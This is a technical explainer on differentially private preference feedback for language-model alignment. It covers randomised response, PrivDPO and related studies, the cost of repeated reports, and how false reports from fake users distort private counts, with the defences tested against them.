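Pooling is much less effective when the item is secret, because a model that combines separate estimates also adds their noise. If 100 rare categories each have 200 thumbs up and 100 thumbs down, the log-odds of their pooled counts would still be undefined in about 40% of surveys. It is therefore much better for devices to merge categories before they report than for the model to share parameters across them.

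### What the theory says about accuracy

Chowdhury and colleagues study a reward that is a weighted sum of d known features, such as the numbers in the last layer of a language model. The prompts and responses are public, and only the preferences are private. With n comparisons, the typical error in the estimated reward is at most proportional to

[(e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1)] × √(d/n)

The factor in square brackets is 1 without privacy and 2.16 at ε = 1. They also prove that no method satisfying the same local privacy guarantee can do fundamentally better, because the extra error from privacy must be at least proportional to √(d/n)/(e^ε − 1).

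The error depends on the number of features instead of the number of responses, because data on one response also helps estimate the scores of others that share its features. By this formula, a model with 20 features would have a fifth of the error of a model with 500 separate scores, if 20 features are enough to describe what users like.

The two bounds depend on ε, d and n in the same way, but their hidden constants can be large. If users nearly always choose A over B, it is hard to tell from their choices whether the reward gap is 4 or 5. Allowing for gaps of up to 4 instead of 1 makes the guaranteed error about 11 times as large.

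Under central label privacy, the developer adds noise only once, to the training objective. Chowdhury and colleagues show that the extra error is roughly proportional to 1/(εn). Collecting four times as many comparisons cuts this error to a quarter but ordinary sampling error only to a half, so with enough data the error from privacy becomes negligible. Under local privacy, four times as many comparisons halves both parts of the error, so privacy increases the error by the same proportion however much data the developer collects. In their simulations on synthetic data, with up to 10,000 comparisons, the local method had the largest error and the non-private method had the smallest.

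The method also extends to choosing the best of K responses. The device reports the choice with generalised randomised response, and the privacy factor becomes (e^ε + K − 1)/(e^ε − 1). At ε = 1, this is 2.2 for two responses, 3.3 for four and 6.8 for ten. A choice among more responses can carry more information, but the noise added for privacy also removes more of it.

### From reward error to a worse chatbot

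*Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* examines how much worse the finished language model becomes. It measures quality as the average reward minus a penalty for differing from the starting model. Developers often use such a penalty to keep a language model from changing too much when they train it to increase reward.

The paper proves an upper bound on the loss in quality, compared with the best possible model, that scales as 1/((e^ε − 1)²n) when ε is at most about 1. It also proves a lower bound with the same dependence on ε and n once there is enough data. At larger ε, the factor in the upper bound is ((e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1))², which approaches 1. Using the first formula there would wrongly imply that private labels become better than true ones.

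The loss in quality falls in proportion to 1/n, faster than the reward error, which falls in proportion to 1/√n. This is because the penalty makes the objective curve smoothly around its best point, so the loss is roughly proportional to the square of the reward error. If quality is measured without the penalty, the known guarantees give a slower rate of 1/((e^ε − 1)√n).

In the formulas for both kinds of guarantee, n private comparisons are equivalent to (2α − 1)²n ordinary ones. A million private comparisons are equivalent to about 60,000 ordinary ones at ε = 0.5, 214,000 at ε = 1, 580,000 at ε = 2 and 929,000 at ε = 4. These numbers apply only if the developer knows which responses each user compared.

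### Responses that users rarely compare

All of these guarantees require comparisons that cover the relevant responses. Chowdhury and colleagues can recover every weight in the reward only if the compared responses differ in every direction of the feature space.

For example, one feature might record whether a response mentions side effects. If the two responses differ on this feature in 1% of a million comparisons, only 10,000 comparisons carry information about it, and at ε = 1 they provide about as much information as 2,100 comparisons without privacy noise. If the responses never differ on it, the reports can't show whether users care about it, regardless of ε or the number of reports.

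The guarantee for the finished language model only requires the data to cover the responses that the best model would give, not those of every possible model. One measure of coverage is the ratio of how often the best model would give a response to how often the starting model does. If the best response to a question makes up 0.1% of the starting model's answers but would make up half of the best model's, the ratio is 500. With enough data, the lower bound grows in proportion to the largest such ratio, so changing the loss function cannot remove this dependence.

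The paper's algorithm handles poor coverage through pessimism, subtracting a margin from each estimated reward that is larger for responses the data cover badly. Randomised labels widen the margin by the same factor of 2.16 at ε = 1. The margin prevents a few lucky reports from giving a rare response an extreme reward, which can happen when a developer converts small counts into log-odds. But it also makes the language model tend to avoid good responses that few people have judged, which is most likely to harm users with unusual needs.

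Collecting new comparisons during training can improve coverage. In the paper's online algorithm, one response comes from the current model and the other from a version that favours uncertain responses. The total loss in quality then grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, and the guarantee no longer depends on how well the starting model's responses covered the best ones. The algorithm requires too much computation to run on large models, so the experiments cover only the fixed-dataset method.

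### Choosing between the two routes

If the developer already knows which responses users judged, training directly on the randomised labels is usually better. Most chatbot responses appear only once, so calibration would have to estimate support for each from a single private vote. At ε = 1, that estimate would be either 158% or −58%. A reward model trained with the corrected or noise-aware loss can still learn from such votes by combining them across similar responses, and it can use the full text instead of a category.

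Counting works better when the item is secret, because the developer has no known response to attach to each label. It also suits a short list of common categories, especially if the developer wants the totals for other purposes. The count-weighted loss is safer than training on log-odds because it doesn't require a separate logarithm for every category. With 20,000 thumbs up and 10,000 down, either method gives a usable but imprecise score. With 200 up and 100 down, the developer should merge categories before collecting reports or rely on other data for the score.

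## What have experiments with language models found?

Experiments with language models have mostly trained on individual private judgements rather than estimated counts, and they usually keep only the label secret. Under those conditions, models of up to 32 billion parameters have learned a good deal from feedback at ε = 1 or below. The experiments provide much less evidence about secret items and rare preferences.

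### PrivDPO and the preference axis

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on comparisons. In effect, it gives each response a score that rises as the model becomes more likely to write that response than it was before training. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a user's label affects this training through only one number per comparison.

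Suppose a user compares responses A and B. The comparison pushes the model's parameters, of which there may be billions, along a line. Moving one way along this line makes A more likely relative to B, and moving the other way makes it less likely. Jiang and colleagues call the line the preference axis. It depends on the text and the current model. The user's choice affects only the direction and size of the push.

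Let r be the current score of A minus the score of B, and let ψ = σ(−r). A user who chose A produces a push of ψ towards A, and a user who chose B produces a push of 1 − ψ towards B. If pushes towards A count as positive, the two possible values are ψ and ψ − 1, which always differ by 1.

Their method, PrivDPO, adds noise only to this number. If the user chose A, it replaces ψ with

- ψ + 1/(e^ε − 1), with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1);
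- ψ − 1 − 1/(e^ε − 1), otherwise.

For example, when ε = 1 and ψ = 0.4, PrivDPO uses a push of 0.98 with probability 0.731 and −1.18 with probability 0.269, which averages 0.4. If the user had chosen B, the two probabilities would be swapped. Either value is therefore at most e times as likely under one choice as under the other.

In practice, PrivDPO multiplies the loss for each comparison by a random number, either 2.45 or −2.95 in this example. This has the same effect as changing the push, and the training software never has to handle each comparison's gradient (a list of how much each parameter should change) separately. For a model with 32 billion parameters, one such gradient can take up more than 100 gigabytes.

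### What its randomised-response baseline leaves out

Jiang and colleagues compare PrivDPO with randomised response, but their baseline uses the ordinary DPO loss, without the correction described in the previous section.

The two methods differ only in that correction. With the corrected loss's weights at ε = 1 (1.58 and −0.58) and ψ = 0.4, a true report for A gives a push of 1.58 × 0.4 + 0.58 × 0.6 = 0.98, and a false report gives −1.18. PrivDPO has the same two values with the same probabilities, and the match is exact for any ψ and ε. PrivDPO is therefore randomised response with the corrected loss. Jiang and colleagues write that simple post-processing of flipped labels can't remove the bias, but the corrected loss removes it this way.

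The match also makes their results relevant to local privacy. In their set-up, the developer holds the true labels, and the guarantee protects users from people who see the trained model. But users' devices could flip the labels instead, and the developer could train with the corrected loss and expect the same accuracy. This would even be better for going through the data several times, because PrivDPO draws new noise on each pass and its privacy loss adds up, whereas the developer can reuse a label flipped once on the device with no further privacy loss.

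### Results on models of 3 to 32 billion parameters

The experiments used three public datasets: 161,000 dialogues that people compared for helpfulness and harmlessness (Anthropic-HH), 92,000 pairs of summaries (TL;DR), and 64,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback. Jiang and colleagues trained each model on each comparison once. They then measured accuracy, the share of comparisons not used in training in which the model scored the preferred response higher, and the reward margin, which is how much higher the preferred response scored on average.

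A Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters reached 63.6% accuracy with PrivDPO and 60.3% with randomised response on Anthropic-HH at ε = 1. DPO without privacy reached 64.8%. The margins were 0.316 for PrivDPO, 0.109 for randomised response and 0.393 for DPO without privacy. The next table gives results for larger models on the same dataset at ε = 0.5, where only 62% of randomised labels are true.

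| Parameters | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, PrivDPO | Margin, uncorrected | Margin, PrivDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 58.6% | 59.4% | 0.040 | 0.154 |
| 7 billion | 58.9% | 63.2% | 0.085 | 0.383 |
| 14 billion | 59.1% | 65.6% | 0.081 | 0.388 |
| 32 billion | 55.5% | 65.2% | 0.056 | 0.358 |

Across all three datasets and three small models at ε = 1, PrivDPO's margin was 2.2 to 2.9 times that of the uncorrected baseline, but its accuracy was only 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points higher. This fits the theory that randomised labels shrink the learned gaps between responses, but the better response usually still scores higher.

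However, removing bias can still lower accuracy if it adds too much noise. Jiang and colleagues also tried two older unbiased methods, which add more noise than PrivDPO because they allow for a push of any size between −1 and 1. One of them, Duchi's mechanism, has nearly five times PrivDPO's variance at ε = 1 and ψ = 0.5. On Anthropic-HH at ε = 1, both methods gave all three small models larger margins but lower accuracy than uncorrected randomised response did.

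GPT-4.1 also judged the models' written answers at ε = 0.5. It preferred PrivDPO's answers to the uncorrected baseline's in 55.5% to 78.9% of comparisons, depending on the model and dataset. It preferred them to ordinary DPO's in 40.2% to 49.6%, so privacy still noticeably reduced answer quality.

The amount of data helps explain why privacy did not hurt the results more. By the formula in the previous section, 161,000 private comparisons are equivalent to about 34,000 ordinary ones at ε = 1 and 9,700 at ε = 0.5. Either number may be enough to teach a pretrained model what most annotators like.

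The correction doesn't obviously explain the size of the advantage over the baseline. When training begins, r is zero for every comparison, so PrivDPO's pushes at ε = 1 are all 2.16 times the uncorrected ones. AdamW, the optimiser in these experiments, largely cancels a constant factor like this because it rescales each step by the size of recent gradients. The correction should therefore matter mainly once the model has learned sizeable gaps. Most of the results come from a single random seed. Preliminary runs with other seeds varied little, but an independent test of the corrected loss would be useful, especially at 32 billion parameters.

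### Leaks before and after the private step

Even if the labels are protected during DPO, another training stage that uses them can leak them. Developers often begin by training the model to imitate the preferred responses, which reveals users' choices. Jiang and colleagues instead train equally on both responses in each pair, so this stage doesn't depend on the labels.

They also tested whether an attacker who knows the prompt and both responses could recover the labels from the finished model. Some preferences are easy to guess from the text, so they compared how much training improved the attacker's guesses on the training data with how much it improved guesses on unseen data. The difference was 7 to 10 percentage points for ordinary DPO and less than 1 point for PrivDPO at ε = 0.5. This was only one simple attack, so the formal guarantee is stronger evidence of protection.

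### PROPS and labels from a partly trained model

PROPS, a method by Teku and colleagues (2025), also protects preference labels under local privacy, but it trains in stages. After each stage, the partly aligned model supplies further labels for the next. These labels use no extra privacy budget if the model has learned only from randomised labels.

The numbers above suggest that this could help more when ε is small. At ε = 0.5, a randomised label is true 62.2% of the time, while the 14-billion-parameter PrivDPO model picked the preferred response 65.6% of the time, so the model's guess was slightly more reliable than the label. At ε = 2, a randomised label is true 88% of the time, and the model's guesses would add much less.

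False reports are independent, so they partly cancel out over many users, but a model tends to make the same mistake on similar prompts, so its labels can reinforce that mistake. If the model has missed an unusual preference, collecting more labels from it won't reveal the preference.

Jiang and colleagues object that PROPS needs several rounds of training, which makes it harder to use on large models. They add that PROPS uses some of the data for ordinary supervised training without privacy protection, so the whole process doesn't satisfy their definition of privacy.

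### Choosing where the errors fall in a ranking

A user who ranks eight responses provides more information than one who compares two, but a full ranking is harder to keep private. In *Rank-Aware Differentially Private Release of Listwise Preferences for LLM Alignment*, the user's device uses the whole ranking to choose a set of B responses to mark as liked, and sends only that set. The rest count as disliked. The developer then trains with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that learns from responses individually labeled good or bad.

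The device chooses the set with the exponential mechanism, a standard tool that makes better outputs exponentially more likely. A response of rank k contributes B + ½ − k to the set's score. With eight responses and B = 4, the contributions run from 3.5 for the favourite to −3.5 for the least liked, and the total score U of a set is the sum for its four members. The device sends each set with probability proportional to

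exp(εU / max{B, m − B})

where m is the number of responses. At ε = 1, it sends the user's true top four only 7.3% of the time, but most of the other likely sets include several of them.

Ordinary randomised response would flip each of the eight labels separately. The paper gives each label a budget of ε/2, because moving one response in the ranking can change at most two labels. Its formulas lead to these chances of a correct label at ε = 1:

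| True rank | Rank-aware method | Randomised response |
|---|---|---|
| 1st or 8th | 73.1% | 62.2% |
| 2nd or 7th | 67.3% | 62.2% |
| 3rd or 6th | 60.7% | 62.2% |
| 4th or 5th | 53.6% | 62.2% |
| Average | 63.7% | 62.2% |

The rank-aware method makes almost as many errors, but concentrates them on responses near the middle of the ranking, where a wrong label does less harm. A version that ignored the order within the top and bottom halves lost this advantage. That version's average win rate was about the same as randomised response's on the smaller of the two models tested.

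The experiments used about 60,000 training prompts with eight responses each. The next table gives the average of four win rates against the same model before preference training.

| Model | ε | Randomised response | Rank-aware method | KTO without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.5 | 48.0% | 51.2% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 1 | 51.1% | 52.9% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 3 | 57.1% | 59.6% | 60.8% |
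| Mistral-7B | 0.5 | 84.0% | 85.2% | 87.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 84.7% | 85.3% | 87.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 3 | 85.8% | 86.7% | 87.1% |

The rank-aware method's gains over randomised response are modest and don't appear on every test. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 prompts, randomised response did better with the small model at both ε = 0.5 and ε = 1. For Mistral-7B at ε = 1, the rank-aware method had the higher average with all three training seeds.

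Mistral reached a win rate of 84% with randomised response at ε = 0.5, although only 56% of the labels were correct. Training may have averaged out the errors over nearly half a million labels, or part of the improvement may come from training on these responses whatever their labels. The reported comparisons don't include a model trained on purely random labels, which would help separate these explanations. Neither private method used a corrected loss.

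### A weaker promise about rankings

The ε in these results bounds the privacy loss when one response moves to a different place in one ranking. The usual definition of LDP compares any two true answers, including a ranking and its exact reverse. The paper gives a general bound of (m − 1)ε for a whole ranking of m responses, which would be 7ε for eight responses.

The exact figure for this mechanism is lower, at 4ε, because reversing the ranking can change a set's score from 8 to −8, and the formula multiplies that difference of 16 by ε/4. Randomised response also reaches 4ε, because reversing the ranking changes all eight labels and each has a budget of ε/2, so the comparison between the methods is fair under either definition. But by the standard used for the running example, the results at ε = 0.5, 1 and 3 have budgets of 2, 4 and 12 for one ranking.

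### Survey answers, and noise that hardly does anything

Qi, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, used the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about subjects such as religion, politics and gender. They combined a group's answers to each question into one, usually the median, and trained a model to predict it. They rewrote each of 94 questions 20 times, which gave 1,500 training examples and 380 test examples, so the test set contained only 19 different questions.

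One set of experiments compared randomised response with DP-SGD, a standard method of central differential privacy that limits the size of each example's gradient and adds noise to the total. Randomised response had the lowest error at most privacy budgets. With the Qwen3.5-9B model, the best average error for randomised response was 8.9% of the answer scale, against 14.5% for DP-SGD and 9.2% without privacy.

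However, randomised response achieved that result at ε = 16. For a question with four possible answers, it changes the label with probability 3/(e^ε + 3), which is 52% at ε = 1, 2% at ε = 5 and about 1 in 2,700 at ε = 9. Fewer than one of the 1,500 labels should therefore change at ε = 9, and at ε = 16 the training data would almost certainly be identical to the original. The slightly lower error than without privacy is therefore probably due to chance in training. DP-SGD's best result was at ε = 513, which also gives no meaningful privacy guarantee.

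A second test used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of opinion questions with the distribution of answers in each country. Qi and colleagues measured how closely the model's answers matched people's, where 1 is a perfect match. The score was 0.686 before training and 0.843 after training without privacy. With randomised response, it was 0.748 at ε = 1 and 0.836 at ε = 5. This is better evidence that useful learning is possible at moderate budgets, but training at ε = 1 lost about 60% of the improvement.

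The survey experiment also differs from local privacy because Qi and colleagues protected the group's combined answer, adding noise only after someone had collected everyone's true answers. They describe drawing the noise separately for each training example, but 20 rewritten questions share one answer, so the privacy losses for that answer add up to 20ε. At ε = 1 with four options, the most common of the 20 noisy labels would be the true answer about 90% of the time.

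The paper's third method, an exponential mechanism that favours the group's most common answer, has yet another privacy guarantee. Its ε describes the protection of one respondent's contribution, so the same ε doesn't mean the same protection as in randomised response. With large groups, the method should need very little noise. By the paper's formula at ε = 1, an answer with 20 more supporters than another is about 22,000 times as likely to be chosen.

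### When a trusted developer protects the whole record

Two studies use the central model to protect the prompt and responses as well as the label, which suits private conversations better.

Cho and Sun add noise only when training the reward model. They keep the language model Gemma-2B-IT fixed and train a single linear layer on top of it to score responses. This limits how much one record can change the gradient, so DP-SGD can enforce its own limit without distorting many gradients. Training a language model itself with DP-SGD has no such natural limit, because the gradient can become very large when the model gives a response a tiny probability.

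The private reward model then picks the best of several responses written by the unchanged language model. This uses no more of the privacy budget, but the reward model can only choose among the responses the language model generates. In one example, a user asked for a chief executive's phone number. The selected response contained an invented number when there were two or four responses to choose from, and was a refusal when there were eight or more.

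Cho and Sun trained on 32,000 Anthropic-HH comparisons and tested on 8,000. Their reward model picked the preferred response 58.9% of the time at ε = 0.5, 59.4% at ε = 1 and 59.7% at ε = 2. Training the language model with private DPO gave about 52%, and privately training both the reward model and the language model gave about 53%.

These percentages aren't fully comparable because the reward model scored responses directly, whereas the other methods used each response's total log-probability, which tends to be lower for long responses regardless of quality. But Jiang and colleagues also found that DP-SGD worked poorly for DPO, reaching only 55% accuracy on a 3-billion-parameter model at ε = 16 and taking six times as long to train as usual. Cho and Sun's reward model improved only slightly with a larger ε, which suggests that the fixed language model limited it more than privacy noise did.

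*Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* presents DPPrefSyn, which creates an artificial dataset that developers can reuse with different models and training methods. It converts each prompt and response into a list of numbers, takes the difference between the preferred and rejected responses, and groups comparisons with similar differences. It then trains a small reward model for each group. All these steps use central differential privacy.

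To create new data, a language model writes several responses to a public prompt. DPPrefSyn picks one of the groups at random, with larger groups more likely, and uses that group's reward model to find the best and worst responses. It discards the pair if the two scores are too close.

At ε = 2, with GPT-4o as the judge, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters won 56.5% of comparisons after DPO on the artificial data and 37.0% after training on real data. Some of this advantage may be unrelated to privacy, because the artificial pairs contain new responses chosen for a clear difference in score.

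### What the studies protect, and from whom

The table compares what ε means in each study whose budgets appear above.

| Study | What one ε covers | Who needs the true judgements | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | one preference label | the developer | 0.5 to 2 |
| Rank-aware release | one response's place in one ranking | only the user's device | 0.5 to 3 |
| Qi and colleagues, randomised response | one training label from a group's answers | whoever combines the answers | best result at 16 |
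| Cho and Sun | one whole record | the developer | 0.5 to 2 |
| DPPrefSyn | one whole record | the developer | 2 for the result above |

Most of the methods, including PROPS, protect only the judgement. PrivDPO provides the strongest evidence at a small privacy budget. The survey model came closest to ordinary training, but at budgets where the noise had almost no effect. The small Qwen model in the ranking study came close to ordinary training only at ε = 3, or 12 for the whole ranking. None of the five studies in the table trains on counts of secret label-item pairs, so none tests the joint scheme from the running example.

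The data also differ from what a chatbot developer would collect. In these experiments, researchers add privacy noise to existing datasets. In the ranking study, scores from a reward model stand in for a user's ranking. Real users might skip questions, press the wrong button or change their behaviour when they learn how their device randomises answers.

### No separate results for rare prompts

The PrivDPO, ranking and survey papers don't report accuracy separately for rare prompts or label-item pairs, and neither do Cho and Sun's main results. Accuracy on these rare cases could fall sharply with little effect on the average. For example, suppose 1% of test prompts concern an unusual need, and privacy noise reduces accuracy on them from 66% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. Overall accuracy would fall by only 0.16 percentage points, well within the variation between training runs.

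Some of the methods also remove rare preferences before the model can learn them. DPPrefSyn discards groups with too few comparisons, because the smallest group determines the privacy loss from training all the reward models. In the survey study, the median does not show minority views separately, even without noise. Cho and Sun come closest to the problem with a proof that compares two worlds in which users' preferences differ on only one rare prompt. The proof shows that differential privacy limits how strongly any method can respond to the few records that reveal the difference.

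Researchers could check accuracy on moderately rare prompts with the data they have. Prompts that make up 1% of a test set of 8,000 comparisons would appear in 80 of them, enough to measure accuracy with a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. But a pair that makes up only 0.02%, like the thumbs down for medical advice in the running example, would appear only once or twice. Researchers would have to deliberately collect comparisons on such rare cases to test them.

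## What do repeated feedback and false reports do?

The calculations so far assume that each user sends one honest report. Users may rate dozens of responses a month, and repeated reports weaken their privacy. Some people may also send false reports to change the results, which can distort private counts far more than false answers distort an ordinary survey.

### Ten reports from one user

Privacy budgets add up across separately randomised reports because the reports' probabilities multiply. If a device sends ten such reports at ε = 1, each can be up to e times as likely under one true answer as under another. All ten together can be up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely, so their combined guarantee is only ε = 10.

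Suppose a device answers the same yes/no question ten times, with fresh noise each time, and sends seven "yes" reports and three "no" reports. An observer who began at even odds should now be 98.2% sure that the true answer is "yes", compared with 73.1% after one "yes". In *RAPPOR*'s example of the coin-tossing survey, 75 "yes" reports out of 100 leave a chance of about 10⁻²⁴ that the true answer is "no".

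If the ten reports are about unrelated judgements, each judgement still has the protection of ε = 1. But judgements are often related, as when a user's ratings of ten answers about an election all reflect one political view. An observer can then combine the reports almost as if they were all about one question.

### Splitting the budget or picking one judgement

Suppose the users in the running example make one judgement a week for ten weeks, and the developer wants a total budget of ε = 1. If each weekly report gets ε = 0.1, OUE's variance per report rises from 3.68 to about 400. The standard deviation of each weekly count rises from 1,919 users to about 20,000, which is as large as the common pair's true count.

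Alternatively, each device can pick one of the ten weeks at random and use the whole privacy budget to report only that week's judgement. Not reporting in the other weeks reveals nothing about the user's answers, because the choice of week doesn't depend on them. The earlier result from Arcolezi and colleagues applies here too, so reporting a single week is best. The table shows how quickly the error grows when devices report more weeks.

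| Judgements each user reports, out of ten | ε for each | Standard deviation of a weekly count (users) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6,070 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 8,850 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 14,100 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 20,000 |

At small ε, OUE's variance is roughly 4/ε² per report. Dividing the budget by ten therefore multiplies the variance of the estimate by about 100, while collecting a tenth as many reports each week multiplies it by only ten.

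Even with the better method, the relative error is the same as if each user had made only one judgement. Over ten weeks, the rare pair would receive 2,000 thumbs down, and the estimate of that total would have a standard deviation of about 19,200.

A device that waits until it has all ten judgements can reduce the error by encoding them together in one report. *Robust Estimation of Sparse Numerical Vectors under Local Differential Privacy* (Zhao, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compares error bounds for users who hold several items. The error grows in proportion to the number of items if the device samples one, but only in proportion to its square root with the best joint encodings. For ten judgements, joint encoding would cut the error to roughly a third of the error from sampling, ignoring constants. The standard deviation would then be about 6,000, still three times the 2,000 thumbs down.

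### Remembering a noisy answer

When a user's answer stays the same, the device can avoid most of the cost of repetition by remembering its randomised answer, a technique called memoisation. RAPPOR does this in two steps:

1. The first time a user gives an answer, the device randomises its row of bits and stores the result. It uses this stored row whenever the user gives the same answer again.
2. For each report, the device randomises the stored row again and sends the new version.

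Without the second step, the device would send the same unusual row every time, and anyone who saw the reports could use that row to track the user. The second step also makes each report more private.

For example, suppose the stored row has one bit per possible answer, and the device flips each bit with probability 1/4 when it creates the row. In each report, the device sends a 1 with probability 3/4 where the stored bit is 1 and with probability 1/2 where it is 0. A single report then has ε ≈ 0.54. An observer who collects enough reports can work out the stored row, but the true answer is still protected at ε ≈ 2.2, however many reports the device sends.

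The server estimates the counts by correcting first for the fresh noise and then for the stored noise. Arcolezi and colleagues found that using OUE for the stored row and symmetric unary encoding for the fresh noise gives better estimates than using either method for both steps.

Memoisation works less well when opinions change. If a user who liked the medical advice begins to dislike it, the device stores a new row. With 1,000 pairs and the probabilities above, about 375 of the stored bits will differ from the old ones. An observer with many reports from before and after can tell that the user's answer changed, and roughly when. The limit of 2.2 applies to what the answer is, so it doesn't cover whether the answer has changed. Each new answer can also use up another 2.2 of the privacy budget.

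The RAPPOR paper states that memoisation is fully effective only if the true value stays the same or changes in an uncorrelated way. Its counterexample is asking users every day for their age in days, since each answer is new but all of them reveal the same birthday.

Memoisation therefore suits a lasting preference, such as whether a user likes short answers. It offers little protection for a stream of judgements on new responses, the data a reward model usually needs.

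### Protecting everything a user has labelled

User-level privacy treats all of a user's judgements as a single secret. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* examines what this does to randomised response when n users each label m comparisons. To keep the total at ε, the device gives each label a budget of ε/m. The guaranteed error in the reward model's parameters is then proportional to

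[(e^(ε/m) + 1)/(e^(ε/m) − 1)] × 1/√(nm)

When users give more labels, the right-hand factor shrinks, but the left-hand factor grows faster, so the reward model becomes less accurate. When m is large, the left-hand factor is close to 2m/ε, and the whole error grows in proportion to √m.

That result depends on splitting the budget. In one of the paper's experiments, 1,800 users label 50 comparisons each at ε = 3, so each label gets ε = 0.06 and is true only 51.5% of the time. By the formula from the section on training, those 90,000 private labels are equivalent to about 81 ordinary ones. If each user sent only one randomly chosen label, using the whole budget, the 1,800 labels would be equivalent to about 1,470 ordinary ones. The paper doesn't test this option, so its randomised-response baseline is weaker than it needs to be.

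The paper's own method, AUP-RLHF, adds noise during training. At each step, it selects a random batch of users and computes an average gradient from each user's labels. It then runs a noisy check of whether most of these averages are close together. If they are, it removes outliers, averages the rest and adds noise in proportion to how spread out the averages are. Averages over more labels tend to be closer together, so they need less noise. In theory, the error now falls as users contribute more labels.

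AUP-RLHF calculates the gradients from the true labels, so users must trust the developer with them. Its privacy guarantee protects users only from people who see the trained model.

The experiments trained reward models to steer Gemma-2-2B and LLaMA-2-7B in summarising Reddit posts and writing film reviews. AUP-RLHF did better than the other private methods in both tasks. But at ε = 3, every private method's summaries won less than half the time when GPT-4 compared them with those of the model before preference training. With Gemma, AUP-RLHF's win rate rose from 39% at ε = 3 to 63% at ε = 8, but ε = 8 is a weak privacy guarantee.

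The number of users also mattered more than the number of labels. With the total number of labels fixed, AUP-RLHF's noise at ε = 3 more than tripled when each user contributed 50 labels instead of 5. At ε = 1 and 50 labels per user, its noise was no lower than that of ordinary user-level DP-SGD (2.43 compared with 2.40).

### Why one false report counts as several people

Calibration divides every count by p − q, which magnifies each report's effect. With OUE at ε = 1, a report with a pair's bit set to 1 adds 3.16 to that pair's estimate, and a report with the bit set to 0 subtracts 1.16, a difference of 1/(p − q), or about 4.3. An honest user who holds the pair sends each value half the time and so adds 1 on average, while an honest user with a different pair adds 0 on average.

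Someone who bypasses the randomisation and always sends a 1 therefore counts as 3.16 holders. If 1,000 of the million users did this for the rare pair, its estimate would rise by about 3,160 on average, and the medical advice would appear to have 65% negative ratings instead of 10%. The same number of false reports would raise the common pair's estimate by only 16%. False reports can also hide complaints, although each one lowers a count by only 1.16.

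GRR is far more vulnerable to false reports on a long list. In the running example, it multiplies each report by 583, so one false report would nearly quadruple the rare pair's count.

The developer can't identify false reports by reading them one at a time. When ε is finite, any report that is possible under one true answer is possible under all of them, so every row of bits could have come from an honest user with any opinion.

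A larger user base doesn't solve the problem either, because the effect of false reports grows in proportion to their number, while random noise grows only with the square root of the number of users. If 0.1% of users send false reports about one pair, the distortion is 1.6 times the standard deviation of the noise with a million users and 16 times with a hundred million.

### False answers and false reports

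People can also lie to their device, which then randomises the lie, so each liar counts as only one person. For reward models and direct preference optimisation, *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) distinguishes between corruption before randomisation, after it, and both.

Whether users give their devices false answers or send false reports directly can change which response appears to win. Suppose 60% of users prefer response A, but 5% of all users, chosen at random, want B to win. If those users give their devices false answers, the estimated support for A falls to 57% at any ε. If they send false reports directly, it falls to 54.1% at ε = 1 and 49.3% at ε = 0.5, so at ε = 0.5 B appears to win. A reward model trained with the corrected loss would have the same problem because the loss gives individual reports the same weights as calibration does.

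*Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (Cheu, Smith and Ullman, 2019) proves that some of this weakness is unavoidable. If k of n users send false reports, any protocol in which each user sends one message can be off by an amount proportional to k/(εn), whereas false answers can shift the result by only k/n. For yes/no questions, no such protocol can reliably distinguish a manipulated even split from a real majority of that size. Honest answers have only a small effect on the reports, so a small change in the reports can look like a large change in opinion.

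False users can do more damage when the list of answers is longer. Cheu and colleagues show that k false users among n can distort the estimated frequencies of d answers by a total proportional to k√d/(εn). A share of false users on the order of ε/√d can therefore make the estimates useless. For 1,000 pairs at ε = 1, that share is around 3%, ignoring constants.

Protocols that are equally accurate with honest users can differ greatly in how well they resist manipulation. Unary encoding, which sends one randomised bit for every possible answer, lets false reports cause about √d times more total distortion than necessary, or about 32 times for d = 1,000 pairs. The most resistant protocols reduce each user's message to one bit and use public randomness to decide what that bit means.

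Local hashing with two buckets works this way if the server chooses the hashing rule. At ε = 1, its standard deviation in the running example is about 2,160 users, only 13% more than OUE's, but at ε = 4 its variance is 14 times OUE's. The short message does little to stop a sender from inflating the count of one chosen pair, because a false report can still add 2.16 to it. The main benefit is that senders can no longer freely choose which combination of pairs a single report supports.

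### How well detection and repair work

*Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2019) showed that fake users could make items of their choice appear popular. In tests, the paper's three countermeasures worked in some scenarios but had little effect in others.

*Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested newer defences on a million synthetic users, 218,477 emoji reports and 723,090 fire-department records. One defence looks for individual fake users by comparing how many answers each report supports with the pattern expected from honest devices. On a scale that combines missed fakes and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, it usually scored about 0.8 against known attacks, while an older method scored about 0.3. But when the false reports imitated the honest pattern more closely, the new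 method scored 0.

Another defence checks the estimates instead of the users. The true counts add up to the number of users, so estimates that add up to much more are suspicious. In the running example, though, the sum of all 1,000 estimates has a standard deviation of about 60,700, so noise could easily hide a false increase of several thousand in one pair. Li and colleagues therefore add up only the estimates that are too large to be plausible noise.

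With OUE at ε = 0.5, this check correctly classified all 40 test cases, half of them manipulated, whenever at least 5% of users were fake. With 1% fake users, it was right 98% of the time on the synthetic data but only 50% on each of the two real datasets, no better than guessing. In the running example, 1% of users could add as much as 31,600 to a pair at ε = 1, enough to make the rare pair look more popular than the common one.

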